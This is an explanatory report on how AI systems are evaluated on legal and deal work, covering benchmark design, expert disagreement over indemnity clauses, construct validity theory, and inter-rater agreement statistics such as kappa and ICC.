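# Evaluating AI on legal and deal work, where no two cases are alike and experts dispute the right answer

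## Why legal and deal work is hard to test

Legal and deal work is the drafting, reading and advising that lawyers and transaction teams do for clients. It covers contracts, court papers, and memos on whether to buy a company and on what terms. Large language models, AI systems that learn from very large bodies of text and write text in reply to a request, now do some of it. Law firms and their clients want to know how good the output is, and whether one system does better than another or better than a lawyer. The usual way to find out is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so anyone can compare systems on the same tasks.

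Benchmarks work best when the tasks resemble one another and each has a correct answer. Much legal work meets neither condition. Two good lawyers can draft different documents from the same papers without either making a mistake.

### How an ordinary benchmark works

*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a conventional benchmark of 2,000 questions on residential tenancy law in New South Wales, covering matters such as rent, bonds, access and the end of a tenancy. The builders fixed a reference outcome for each question in advance, called the ground truth or key, and they score a system's output against it. They used 1,400 questions for training, 300 for validation (choosing settings) and 300 for a held-out test set, which developers keep out of training and tuning so that the score reflects performance on new cases. Questions from the same underlying legal issue all went into the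 same part, because a near-copy in the training data could give away a test answer. The accuracy score is the share of test questions on which the system's answer matches the key, so a system with 240 matches out of 300 scores 80%.

That number rests on assumptions that are easy to accept in tenancy law. The questions are numerous and similar enough for 300 of them to represent the next 300. Each has one right answer, and any output that differs from the answer key is wrong. The right answer also doesn't depend on who is asking, so a landlord and a tenant who ask how much notice the law requires should get the same reply.

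Early legal benchmarks mostly followed this plan. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes several of them, including the widely used LegalBench, as scoring models against labels or reference answers set beforehand. These benchmarks were also large. A table in *PLawBench* (2026) lists about 10,000 items for LegalBench and more than 90,000 for the Chinese LawBench, compared with 850 for PLawBench itself, which uses open-ended tasks from legal practice. BigLaw Bench, a private collection of law-firm tasks from the legal AI company Harvey, has 100, and Yang and colleagues drew 30 of them for public release. With 30 tasks, one answer moves an accuracy score by more than three percentage points.

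### An indemnity clause

Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $50 million for a company, ten times its yearly earnings of $5 million. The seller states in the contract that no major customer has announced plans to cut its orders. An indemnity clause sets out what the seller must pay if such a statement is false.

In the sale of a company, the buyer's lawyer drafts a clause that makes the seller cover all losses up to the full price of $50 million, for claims made within 24 months, whether or not the buyer already knew of the problem. The seller's lawyer sends back a clause with a cap of $500,000, a limit of 12 months, and no claims for anything the buyer knew before the sale closed. Each draft is good work for one client and would be poor work for the other. The harshest draft is also not always the best one for the side that proposes it. A buyer who insists on the $50 million cap may lose the company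 if three rival bidders are waiting, but may succeed if the seller needs cash by the end of the month. After some days the two sides sign a clause with a cap of $5 million, a limit of 15 months, and no mention of what the buyer knew.

Those last figures are ordinary. Seyfarth's *2026 Middle Market M&A SurveyBook* (2026), a law firm's review of more than 160 acquisition agreements, found a median cap of 10% of the price and a median time limit of 15 months in deals without insurance. In deals with insurance against false statements, the median cap was 0.3%, which would be $150,000 here. Mondaq's *On better terms* reports that 49% of sampled Canadian deals set the cap at the full value of the transaction. Pearlman and Paterno's *Announcing the ABA's 2025 Private Target Mergers & Acquisitions Deal Points Study* reports that the seller's statements did not survive closing in 41% of 139 agreements.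 A lawyer can use such surveys to argue that a demand is normal, but not to find a correct clause. SRS Acquiom's *July 2026 M&A Insights Newsletter* (2026) still calls indemnification provisions "highly customized".

A benchmark builder would have trouble finding an answer key for this task. If the key were the signed clause, both opening drafts would score badly, even though each did what its author intended. A system that wrote well for the seller would fail if the key were the buyer's draft. Automatically comparing wording does not help either. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that measures of surface similarity may miss whether legal reasoning is correct or sound. The next sale will also have a different company, different bidders and a different weak spot, so success on this clause is little evidence of success on the next.

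### Four reasons why experts differ

Two lawyers may disagree about an indemnity clause because one of them made a mistake, because the law is unsettled, because they serve different clients or accept different risks, or because they weigh the same qualities differently. An evaluator needs to know the reason, since more care resolves only some of these disagreements.

Disagreements caused by a mistake are the easiest to settle. If a lawyer reports that the seller's liability can never exceed $5 million after overlooking an exception for fraud two pages later, someone can point to the exception and end the disagreement. *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024) gives some idea of how much a second look helps. In the study, law students marked obligations, prohibitions, exceptions and similar elements in 200 legal provisions. They then learned where they had disagreed,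 but not what the others had marked, and could change their answers. Agreement rose in most categories, though it fell slightly for the students' marking of conditional rules. For prohibitions it rose from 0.49 to 0.71, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the gain may not come from corrected mistakes, because a student who learns that an answer is disputed may guess what the others chose.

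Unsettled law is a different problem. The signed clause, for example, does not specify whether a buyer who knew that a statement was false can still claim under the indemnity. Deal lawyers call such a claim sandbagging. Delaware law governed 78% of the agreements in Seyfarth's survey, and *Sandbagging the Unsophisticated Seller* (2024) recounts that the state's supreme court remarked in 2018 that it had not yet resolved the question. *Chancery Court Clarifies Delaware's Stance on Sandbagging and Transaction Multiple for Damages* (Favia, Dhanawade and Stanger, 2025) describes a trial-court ruling of February 2025, *In re Dura Medic*, that favours the buyer. The judge reasoned that the seller's statements allocate risk, so the buyer need not show that it relied on them. The supreme court's July 2026 decision in *Paragon Metals v. Smith*, analysed in *Are Hints Disclosures?* (Dhanawade, Favia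 and Stanger, 2026), leaves the question open for indemnities because it concerned fraud, where the buyer must prove justifiable reliance.

One careful lawyer may now advise the buyer that the contract can safely stay silent, and another may advise it to use some of its bargaining power to get an express term. Further research will show both lawyers the same uncertainty without removing it. A supreme court ruling would remove it, but could also make a benchmark's answer key wrong overnight. Time can also reduce disagreement. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023) had two human rights lawyers mark the facts that mattered in 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The lawyers agreed more on cases that had split the judges than on cases that had not, perhaps because the law had settled by the time they read them.

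The two drafts conflict because the lawyers have different clients and face different risks. However careful they are, the buyer's lawyer and the seller's lawyer will not write the same clause, and they would be failing in their duty if they did. But a better description of the task helps. One of the BigLaw Bench tasks that Yang and colleagues released is to revise an indemnification clause to make it more favourable to the client, which settles the side but not how far to push. Xu and colleagues concluded that their experts disagreed mainly because the legal context was underspecified. Average agreement was 0.09 on complaints that the court's own database had left out, which were mostly secondary, against 0.28 on the rest. The experts wanted to know which complaint was the main one but had not been told. The sample was small (76 pairs of a case and a complaint), but stating the client, the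 aims and the bargaining position in the task is an easy remedy.

Two lawyers with the same client and the same instructions can still disagree. One prefers a short clause that the seller will sign tomorrow, while the other wants three pages that cover every contingency. Both see that the short version is clearer and the long one safer, but they weigh clarity and safety differently. A firm can produce agreement by imposing a house style, but that does not show that the rejected preference was wrong.

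A contested case is a task on which competent experts disagree for any reason other than carelessness. In practice the reasons for disagreement overlap, and an evaluator cannot distinguish them by looking only at two conflicting answers, so the lawyers have to explain their choices.

### Two senses of "negotiated"

The parties to a deal negotiate its text, so the signed wording reflects their bargaining power as much as their lawyers' skill. A $5 million cap, for example, is correct only in the sense that both sides signed it. A test that rewarded drafts for closeness to the signed clause would partly measure which side had more bargaining power. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a score measures the quality it is supposed to measure.

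Graders also negotiate the label that a benchmark will treat as true. In *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023), a team labelled the style of reasoning in paragraphs of United States Supreme Court opinions and settled low-confidence labels by discussion and majority vote. Other graders agree on the rules beforehand. In *Annotators-in-the-loop* (2023), Zanoli, Barbini and colleagues had nine Italian lawyers revise their labelling scheme together over three meetings. They note that it is more common to let a senior person settle disagreements. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) used that method for French court decisions. Two legally trained annotators disagreed on 339 of 1,015 items, and a third person decided each dispute, siding with the same annotator in 73.5% of them. A different third person might have produced a noticeably different answer key.

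In the study of EU legislation, one of the researchers reviewed the conflicts that remained after the students' second look, to correct errors and leave only genuine disagreement. Agreement on prohibitions jumped to 0.98. The researchers distrusted this result and thought it more likely that the arbiter had applied his personal reading of the guidelines. High agreement after arbitration is therefore weak evidence that the experts ever agreed.

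Published benchmarks often don't explain how their answers were labelled. *I beg to differ*, Braun's review of how builders of legal data sets handle disagreement, found that explanations of the labelling process were frequently missing or only a sentence long. This omission matters because an answer scored as an error may be defensible. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), legal experts reviewed a model's misclassifications in two difficult categories and judged about half of them reasonable. *Validate Your Authority* (2026), which tested how well models classify the way later cases treat earlier ones, also acknowledges that some answers it scored as incorrect might be "not wrong" to a lawyer.

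### Questions that do have a plain answer

Some legal questions still have plain answers, such as whether a case exists, what a court held in it and what figure a clause contains. A system that invents a precedent is wrong whichever side it works for. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) had the professors who wrote the contract-law questions label them as having a clear answer, turning on a vague standard, or having no clear rule or precedent to settle them. For the last two kinds, Salinas and colleagues say the quality of an answer depends on the strength of its argument, whichever result it reaches.

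A test can keep a single answer key by dropping unclear cases. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) tests how models revise their decisions after an expert disagrees, using 1,989 yes-or-no items, 800 of them about contracts. It excludes labels such as "Maybe" and "Neutral". That suits an experiment in which a reversal has to be plainly right or wrong, but the items would be a misleading sample of the questions lawyers actually get.

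Most real tasks mix the two sorts of question. Suppose that after the sale a major customer cuts its orders, as it had warned the seller it would, and the company's yearly earnings fall by $600,000. The buyer asks for a memo on what it can recover. The memo must give the cap and the deadline correctly, and a grader can check both against the contract in a minute. It must also say how large the loss is, which could be one year's lost earnings of $600,000. But the buyer paid ten times earnings, so it can argue that it overpaid by $6 million, and the cap would let it recover $5 million of that. In *Dura Medic* the court multiplied the lost earnings by the ratio used to set the price, under a contract that expressly allowed such damages without stating when they applied. The invented clause mentions only "losses", so a careful memo would have to argue whether it allows them too. If the seller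 still manages the business, whether to sue at all depends on how much trouble the buyer is willing to risk.

### How graders score open-ended work

Evaluators have two main ways to score a document like that memo. One is a rubric, a list of criteria, written before grading, that an answer must meet. For the memo, it might require the correct cap, the correct deadline and a discussion of the two measures of loss. The rubrics in BigLaw Bench also subtract points for faults such as invented material. The other is a pairwise comparison, in which a grader sees two answers to the same task and picks the better one. In the study by Salinas and colleagues, the professors chose which of two anonymous answers they would rather give a student.

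Either method can use human graders or an LLM judge, a large language model that grades the output of an AI system or a person. LLM judges are cheap enough to grade far more answers than lawyers have time for, but they have known biases, such as favouring longer answers.

Rubrics and comparisons between two drafts both let different answers score well, unlike a single answer key, but the grader's preferences still affect the result. A lawyer who likes long indemnity clauses can write a rubric that lists many contingencies to cover, or choose the draft with the longer clause without saying why. With a rubric, other lawyers can at least read the criteria and object.

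## What a test score is supposed to mean

Suppose a system meets 18 of the 20 criteria in a rubric for the buyer's memo. Its score of 90% describes one memo about one sale. A law firm wants to know something broader, such as whether the system writes good deal memos in general, which nobody can observe directly. Psychologists had the same problem measuring anxiety and intelligence, and they developed most of the theory that AI evaluators now use.

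### Constructs and criteria

A construct is a quality that a tester wants to measure but cannot observe. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) applied the word to attributes of people, such as cheerfulness or the ability to plan experiments. Skill at legal drafting is also a construct, whether in a lawyer or a language model.

Some tests do not need construct validity. An employer who has job applicants move wooden blocks can later compare their scores with their output at work. Output is the criterion, an outside measure that the employer accepts as what the test should predict, and the employer needs only a high correlation between scores and output. Cronbach and Meehl argue that construct validity becomes necessary when no available criterion fully captures the quality being tested.

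Legal drafting has no fully adequate standard for checking a test score. The signed clause reflects bargaining power, and a senior partner's mark reflects one reader's taste as well as the quality of the draft. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. They argue that such a rating may measure rigidity no better than the test it is used to check.

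The evidence then has to come from a pattern of results. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a Test X whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they show no such tendency.) Test X might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. A correlation of 0.68 with an established anxiety scale supports the anxiety explanation, and negligible correlations with social class and career aims count against ambition. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of expected relations around a construct its nomological network, from a Greek word that Trochim, in *The Nomological Network*, translates as "lawful".

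They also recommend comparing groups that ought to differ. If first-year law students scored as well as partners with 20 years of deal experience on a drafting test, the test would be hard to defend. Higher scores for the partners would support the test, but less strongly, since knowing the standard forms might explain the gap.

Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists quantify construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl advised, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

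### Four kinds of evidence

A test has content validity if its tasks are a fair sample of the work the evaluator wants to measure. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, ranks them on the LegalBench benchmark. Its *LegalBench* page describes six types of task: spotting issues, recalling rules, predicting outcomes, applying rules, interpreting text and recognising the purpose of a legal argument. These cover a good deal of legal reasoning, but none involves drafting a contract, so a LegalBench score has little content validity as a measure of drafting.

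Criterion validity is the correlation between a test score and an outside measure that the evaluator accepts as a standard. Suppose a system reads the contracts from 50 completed acquisitions and lists the customers and lenders whose consent the buyer needed. An evaluator could compare each list with the consents that customers and lenders later demanded. Case outcomes can be the standard for predictions about litigation, though they have their own problems.

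Convergent validity requires that different measures of the same construct agree. If a multiple-choice test on consent clauses and a lawyer-graded memo about consents both measure skill at reading such clauses, they should rank systems in a similar order. Measures that look reasonable can fail this check. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of ways to grade written legal answers, cites results for legal summaries in which experts' scores correlated at only 0.13 to 0.21 with ROUGE, an automatic measure of how much wording a text shares with a reference text. ROUGE therefore mostly failed to measure what the experts valued in those summaries.

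A measure has discriminant validity when it correlates less with measures of other things than with measures of the same thing. If scores on a drafting test correlate as closely with scores on a chemistry exam as with scores on a second drafting test, the evaluator has no evidence that the test measures a specifically legal skill. The same worry arises if the scores correlate with the length of the drafts.

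The psychologist Samuel Messick argued that these are all evidence for a single judgement about what a score means, not separate kinds of validity from which a tester can pick the most convenient. He wanted that judgement to include the consequences of using the test. Messick also named two ways a test can fail to measure its construct properly. It can leave out part of the construct, as a test of deal work does if it contains no negotiation. Or its scores can depend on something irrelevant, such as whether a system produces its answer in the file format the grading software requires.

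### The chain behind one claim

Validity is a property of the claims people base on a test's scores, not of the test itself. Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* defines validation as evaluating how plausible those claims are. The evaluator first sets out the inferences that lead from the answers to the claim, then examines each one. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, distinguishes four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications, meaning the decision someone makes because of the score.

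Take the claim that an AI system can review change-of-control clauses. Such a clause gives a company's customer, lender or landlord rights, often including the right to end the contract, if the company gets a new owner. Before a sale, the buyer's lawyers search the company's contracts for these clauses. Suppose a benchmark builder picks 100 clauses from published contracts, the system labels each one by whether a sale would require the other party's consent, and 92 labels match the answer key.

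Scoring is the step from the system's labels to the number 92. Some clauses forbid the company to transfer the contract "by operation of law" without mentioning a new owner, and competent lawyers can disagree about whether a merger triggers them. If the answer key is based on one view, a label based on the other is scored as an error even though it is defensible. According to *Validation of educational assessments*, evidence for this step includes how the builders worded and tried out the questions, and how they chose and trained the graders.

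Generalisation is the step from these 100 clauses to all the clauses the builder could have picked. If the builder drew them at random, a score of 92 is compatible with a true rate between about 85% and 96%. If half come from one law firm's template, the range is wider, because a system that reads the template correctly once will probably do so every time.

Extrapolation is the step from the test to real deals. In the test, someone has already found the clause, but in a sale the system may have to find it among 600 contracts. Some may be badly scanned, some may have been changed by a later letter, and some may define "control" in a separate document.

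The decision depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the system misses a clause in a major customer's contract, the customer may leave after the sale, and the buyer may have overpaid by millions of dollars. A false alarm takes a lawyer a few minutes to check. The same score of 92 could justify using the system as a second reader but not as the only reader. The score also doesn't show how many of the eight errors were missed clauses, which an evaluator would want to know.

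*A contemporary approach to validity arguments* advises testers to concentrate on the most questionable assumption in the chain. When cases are unique, that assumption is usually extrapolation. A larger test helps with generalisation. With 500 clauses and the same share correct, the range narrows to about 89% to 94%. But more clauses of the same kind don't show how the system will handle a deal that depends on a clause unlike any of them. Generalisation is easier for change-of-control clauses because thousands of similar ones exist. Nobody can list the population of negotiated indemnities from which a test should sample, so for that work generalisation is questionable too.

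Testing can still be useful when every case is unique. Cronbach and Meehl observed that a counsellor often has to predict how someone will behave in a situation for which no earlier correlation exists, and must rely on a general construct such as anxiety. A firm choosing a system for next month's deal is in the same position. If the system has a general skill at reading contracts, its score on old contracts is some guide to how well it will read a new one. Whether AI systems have such general skills is partly a statistical question.

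### Constructs as hidden factors

The simplest mathematical treatment is the latent factor model, in which a few hidden quantities explain the scores on many tests. For one system, the model is

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of the system's test scores and f is the list of its levels on the hidden constructs. L is a table of loadings, which state how strongly each test depends on each construct, and e is the error: whatever is peculiar to one test, such as confusing wording or an awkward answer format. With two constructs and three legal tests, the loadings might look like this (the numbers are invented):

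| Test | Clause reading | Drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on consent clauses | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Written memo on consents | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Drafting an indemnity | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If a system's clause reading is one unit above average and its drafting is half a unit below, the model predicts a multiple-choice score of 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.75 units above average. If the system scores 0.9, the error is 0.15. The loadings also make convergent and discriminant validity precise. Convergent validity appears in the first two tests' high loadings on clause reading, and discriminant validity in the indemnity test's much lower loading.

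In practice, the loadings and levels are unknown, so a researcher estimates both from the scores of many systems on many tests. There must be more tests than constructs. The amount of data needed grows quickly with the size of the model, and a model with 19 tests and five constructs has more than 100 unknown quantities.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, had enough data for that: the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of multiple-choice questions, from tracking shuffled objects to detecting sarcasm. Scores on almost any two sets were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.64. In the ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tests shared. Models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, tended to score higher on this factor. An earlier study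 of models from the same leaderboard had named a similar factor "Artificial General Ability", but Kearns argues that the factor is largely a stand-in for model size.

Kearns then built a model in which size influences the hidden capabilities and test scores follow an S-shaped curve. This model produced three factors, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, instead of a single dominant one. Kearns attributes the change to separating size from capability, but a version with the S-shaped curve and no size term split the variance almost identically (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve probably accounts for most of the change. Adding size did improve the balance between fit and simplicity. The new model also predicted scores on question sets left out of the analysis better than an established alternative for 12 of 19 sets, though the average improvement was not statistically significant.

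The method assumes that the models are a sample from some population, and Kearns doubts that this holds. Companies may release only the models that did well in their own tests, and the field changes quickly. Nearly identical models are another problem. The earlier study reduced 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones, whereas Kearns kept every model with complete results. The questions were all multiple-choice puzzles, which are very different from legal practice. A legal version would need a dozen or more legal tests, some open-ended, and hundreds of systems that had taken them all.

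### What benchmark builders report

Most benchmark builders do much less than this. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. They started with 46,114 articles, filtered them by keyword and with an AI model, and divided the rest among 29 expert reviewers.

Most of the benchmark articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions (47.8%) concerned a quality with several competing definitions or no clear one. "Legal reasoning" would be one example. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

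Benchmark builders often chose data for convenience. In 12.3% of benchmarks they used only data they already had, and in another 27.0% they used some. About 55% of benchmarks included items chosen deliberately to cover a defined range of tasks, and 17.1% included items drawn at random from such a range. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so readers of the rest had no stated basis for judging whether a lead was real or due to chance. A little over half (53.4%) had any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure.

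These figures are themselves somewhat uncertain. Two reviewers read each of 46 articles, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, such as Harvey's BigLaw Bench.

### The format of the answer

Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed scored at least some answers by exact match with a key. This method costs little to run and is highly reliable, meaning the score hardly changes with the grader or the occasion. But a reliable test can still lack validity if it doesn't measure the intended skill. For example, counting the words in a contract is perfectly reliable but measures no legal skill.

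Exact matching needs closed questions, whose possible answers are fixed in advance. A closed question can test a different construct from an open question about the same law. Someone choosing among four descriptions of a consent clause only has to recognise the right one, while someone writing a memo has to notice that the clause matters, work out what it means for this particular buyer and decide how much space to give it.

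Early results with GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, fit this account. Nagl reports that its help raised law students' multiple-choice results by 29 percentile points but did not improve their essays. An evaluator who used only the multiple-choice questions would have concluded that GPT-4 helped law students greatly. On the American bar exam, the model's own performance was also weakest on the essays, at about the 42nd percentile against the 62nd overall. These figures are weak evidence of how well current models write essays, but they show how much a conclusion can depend on the test's format.

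For current models, one can compare two rankings that Vals AI publishes. LegalBench consists mostly of closed questions, and Claude Fable 5 led it on 1 October 2026 with 88.56%. The other ranking, Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, covers Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, on which systems produce legal documents from a folder of files and pass a task only if they meet every criterion in its rubric. Gemini 4 Argon led the 44 models there on 19 November with 27.08%. The percentages are not comparable, since the second counts only flawless work, but the order of the models is. Five models from the upper part of the LegalBench ranking appear on both:

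| Model | LegalBench accuracy (rank) | Legal Agent Benchmark tasks passed (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.30% (3) | 27.08% (1) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.99% (7) | 12.08% (22) |
| Kimi K3 | 86.21% (14) | 12.92% (20) |
| GLM 5.3 | 84.84% (27) | 14.58% (15) |
| Grok 4.7 | 84.39% (32) | 18.33% (9) |

Gemini 4 Argon is ahead of the other four on both benchmarks. Below it the order is exactly reversed, so the rank correlation among the five is zero. But these models are within four percentage points of one another on LegalBench, and differences that small can easily be due to chance. Across all 13 models that appear on both leaderboards, the rank correlation is about 0.66, with a plausible range of roughly 0.2 to 0.9. It rises to about 0.81 when only the 11 models whose names match exactly are counted.

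If the correlation were at the bottom of that range, a firm choosing a system to produce documents could learn little from LegalBench. But such a low correlation would not establish that the formats require different legal skills. Cronbach and Meehl warned that when two tests correlate less than expected, the result alone cannot show whether the fault is in one test, the other, or the idea of the construct. The Legal Agent Benchmark also requires a system to open spreadsheets and edit Word files, and a model may fail at those tasks for reasons unrelated to law.

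Random error lowers correlations too. Suppose the two benchmarks measured exactly the same skill, with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 on a scale where 1 means no random error. The highest correlation one could expect is the square root of 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.67. The observed 0.66 is therefore compatible with a single shared skill.

The correlation of 0.66 between the two legal benchmarks is equally compatible with no specifically legal skill. Kearns analysed puzzles that were not about law and found an average correlation between sets of 0.64, with single pairs ranging from 0.11 for dissimilar sets to 0.93 for similar ones. The two figures come from different samples of models, so their similarity is only suggestive. But even a correlation of 0.9 between the legal benchmarks would not be evidence of legal ability without a comparison with non-legal tests.

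An experiment that changed only the answer format would be more informative. The same systems could answer questions about one set of contracts twice, first by choosing among fixed options and then by writing a memo for the buyer. The prompt would include the text of the contracts, so file handling wouldn't affect the results. Lawyers would grade the memos, so the results would depend on how much they agreed with one another.

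## How far experts agree with one another

If three lawyers give the same memo 4, 9 and 12 points out of 18, a benchmark that relies on one of them could record any of those scores as the ground truth. An evaluator who uses expert grades therefore has to measure how closely the experts agree. Several statistics do this, and the choice of statistic can greatly change how much the experts appear to agree.

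### Measuring agreement on labels

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two people give the same label. It can be high for reasons unrelated to expert judgment. For example, if few contracts in a pile need a third party's consent, two lawyers could label every contract "no consent needed" without reading any of them and agree 100% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement one would expect by chance:

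κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each person uses each label. In the invented example below, two lawyers label two sets of 100 contracts. Each lawyer labels 50 contracts as needing consent in the first set and 6 in the second.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Both lawyers: consent needed | 46 | 2 |
| Both lawyers: no consent needed | 46 | 90 |
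| The lawyers disagree | 8 | 8 |
| Percentage agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 89% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.84 | 0.29 |

In the second set, chance agreement is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94, or about 0.89, so 92% is only slightly better than chance. The low kappa points to a real problem here, although some researchers treat it in such cases as a quirk of the formula. Between them, the two lawyers flagged 10 contracts, but they agreed on only two of those, so the 92% comes almost entirely from contracts that neither flagged. A buyer would ask for a very different list of consents depending on which lawyer they relied on.

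Raw agreement can also be low, even when the possible answers are fixed in advance. In *LegalBench.PT* (2025), a benchmark of Portuguese law, pairs of participants who answered the same closed questions agreed on average 62.4% of the time. When both gave the same answer but it differed from the key, the benchmark's builders suspected that the key might be wrong.

### Measuring agreement on grades

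Cohen's kappa counts a disagreement between 7 and 8 points as heavily as one between 1 and 8. Weighted kappa gives larger gaps more weight, usually the square of the gap, so a four-point gap counts 16 times as much as a one-point gap. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the weighted disagreement expected by chance.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form but works with any number of graders, and with gaps in the data:

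α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For numerical grades, observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two grades for the same answer. Expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two grades in the data set. Alpha is 1 if the graders always agree, 0 if their grades for the same answer differ as much as grades picked at random, and negative if they differ more.

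The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance in grades that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = answer variance / (answer variance + grader variance + remaining variance)

Grader variance here means differences in severity, which an ordinary correlation ignores. Suppose one grader gives three memos 6, 9 and 12 points, and another gives them 3, 6 and 9. The correlation is perfect, but the ICC is 9 / (9 + 4.5), or 0.67, because the second grader is always three points harsher. This doesn't change how the memos rank, but if the pass mark is 5, the first memo passes with one grader and fails with the other.

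### The law professors of 1968

*The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School* (Klein and Hart, 1968) used a one-hour question that 16 law schools had included in their final contracts exams. The professor at each school sent in five answers, and each professor then graded copies of all 80 on a five-point scale. The reliability (ICC) of a single professor's grades was 0.58, and the reliability of the average grade across all 16 professors was 0.96.

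The Spearman-Brown formula connects the two figures. If one grader has reliability r, the average of k graders has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nagl counts 17 professors, which gives 17 × 0.58 / (1 + 16 × 0.58) = 0.96, and 16 professors would give the same result to two decimals. The formula works because averaging preserves the differences between the answers but divides the variance of the graders' errors by the number of graders. Most of the gain comes from the first few professors, since three would give 0.81 and seven would give 0.91.

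Klein and Hart concluded that the professors agreed with one another "highly", whereas Nagl cites the same figure of 0.58 to show that graders disagree. Which reading applies depends mostly on how many graders will be used, because 0.58 is encouraging for someone who can afford a panel but worrying for someone who has only one professor.

Spearman-Brown also assumes that the graders' errors are unrelated. If all the professors share a preference, averaging preserves it. The panel's average grade correlated at 0.56 with answer length and at 0.25 with handwriting quality. The average grade from two laymen correlated at 0.63 with the professors'. Longer answers may contain more law, and the laymen may have recognised clear thinking, but we cannot tell from a reliability of 0.96 whether the panel was measuring legal skill or something that usually accompanies it.

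### German exam scripts

Hufeld (2024), in *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* ("Every correction a different grade"), tested graders who worked without a scoring scheme. Fifteen students at the University of Munich had written answers to the same mock exam in administrative law. Hufeld sent ten of these scripts to each of 23 graders, with the facts and a model solution, and asked them to grade as they normally would. Each script received 15 or 16 grades on the German scale of 0 to 18, on which 4 is a pass.

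The highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average. One script received grades ranging from 4 to 14. Four scripts had failing average grades, but 27 of their 61 individual grades were passes. Hufeld estimated that only 42% of grades for a typical script fall within one point of its average.

The figure of 6.47 overstates how much two graders typically disagree, because a range grows with the number of graders. The standard deviation of the grades for one script averaged 1.85 points, so two graders picked at random would typically differ by about two points. That is still half the score needed to pass.

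Hufeld reports three ICCs, each for five scripts: 0.62, 0.86 and 0.50. Hufeld suggests that graders agree better on some scripts than on others. The published grades allow a different explanation, once one splits their variance into its parts:

| Scripts | Between scripts | Graders' severity | Remainder | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.62 |
| 6 to 10 | 21.3 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.86 |
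| 11 to 15 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.50 |

The graders disagreed almost exactly as much about scripts 6 to 10 as about scripts 1 to 5. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was higher for scripts 6 to 10 because they differed more in quality, with one outstanding answer and two clear failures. An evaluator can raise the ICC by including some very good and very bad answers, without improving the grading. If the systems under test are all competent, their answers will be closer in quality, and the same graders will look less reliable.

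*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German law, gave its graders a rubric of ten general criteria. Three graders scored each of 45 case solutions without knowing whether a person, a person with AI help or an AI system had written it. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.63 for a single grader and 0.84 for the average of three, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. The highest and lowest of the three grades differed by 5.2 points on average on the 18-point scale. Three of Hufeld's graders would have differed by only about three points, although Nagl and colleagues describe their result as within the range that Hufeld found. Apparently, the BenGER graders disagreed more but reached a similar ICC because the solutions they graded varied more.

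Graders may agree more when they use a rubric written for the particular task than when they use general criteria. Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues (2025), in *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata*, compared graders with and without a scheme that assigned points to each part of the expected solution. According to Nagl, the spread of grades was 5.25 points without the scheme and 2.94 with it. The two groups consisted of different graders, which may explain part of the gap.

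### One expert as the answer key

In these studies, the reliability of a single competent grader is about 0.6, which means that roughly 40% of the variance in that grader's scores would not appear in a colleague's. Many evaluations still use only one grader. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), seven law-faculty experts graded AI answers, one expert for each subject. If answers in one subject score lower, readers cannot tell whether the AI system is weaker there or the grader is harsher.

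One expert may be enough to roughly compare very different systems, but an evaluator needs more to apply a pass mark or detect a small lead. With Hufeld's spread, the average of three grades would still have a standard error of about 1.1 points.

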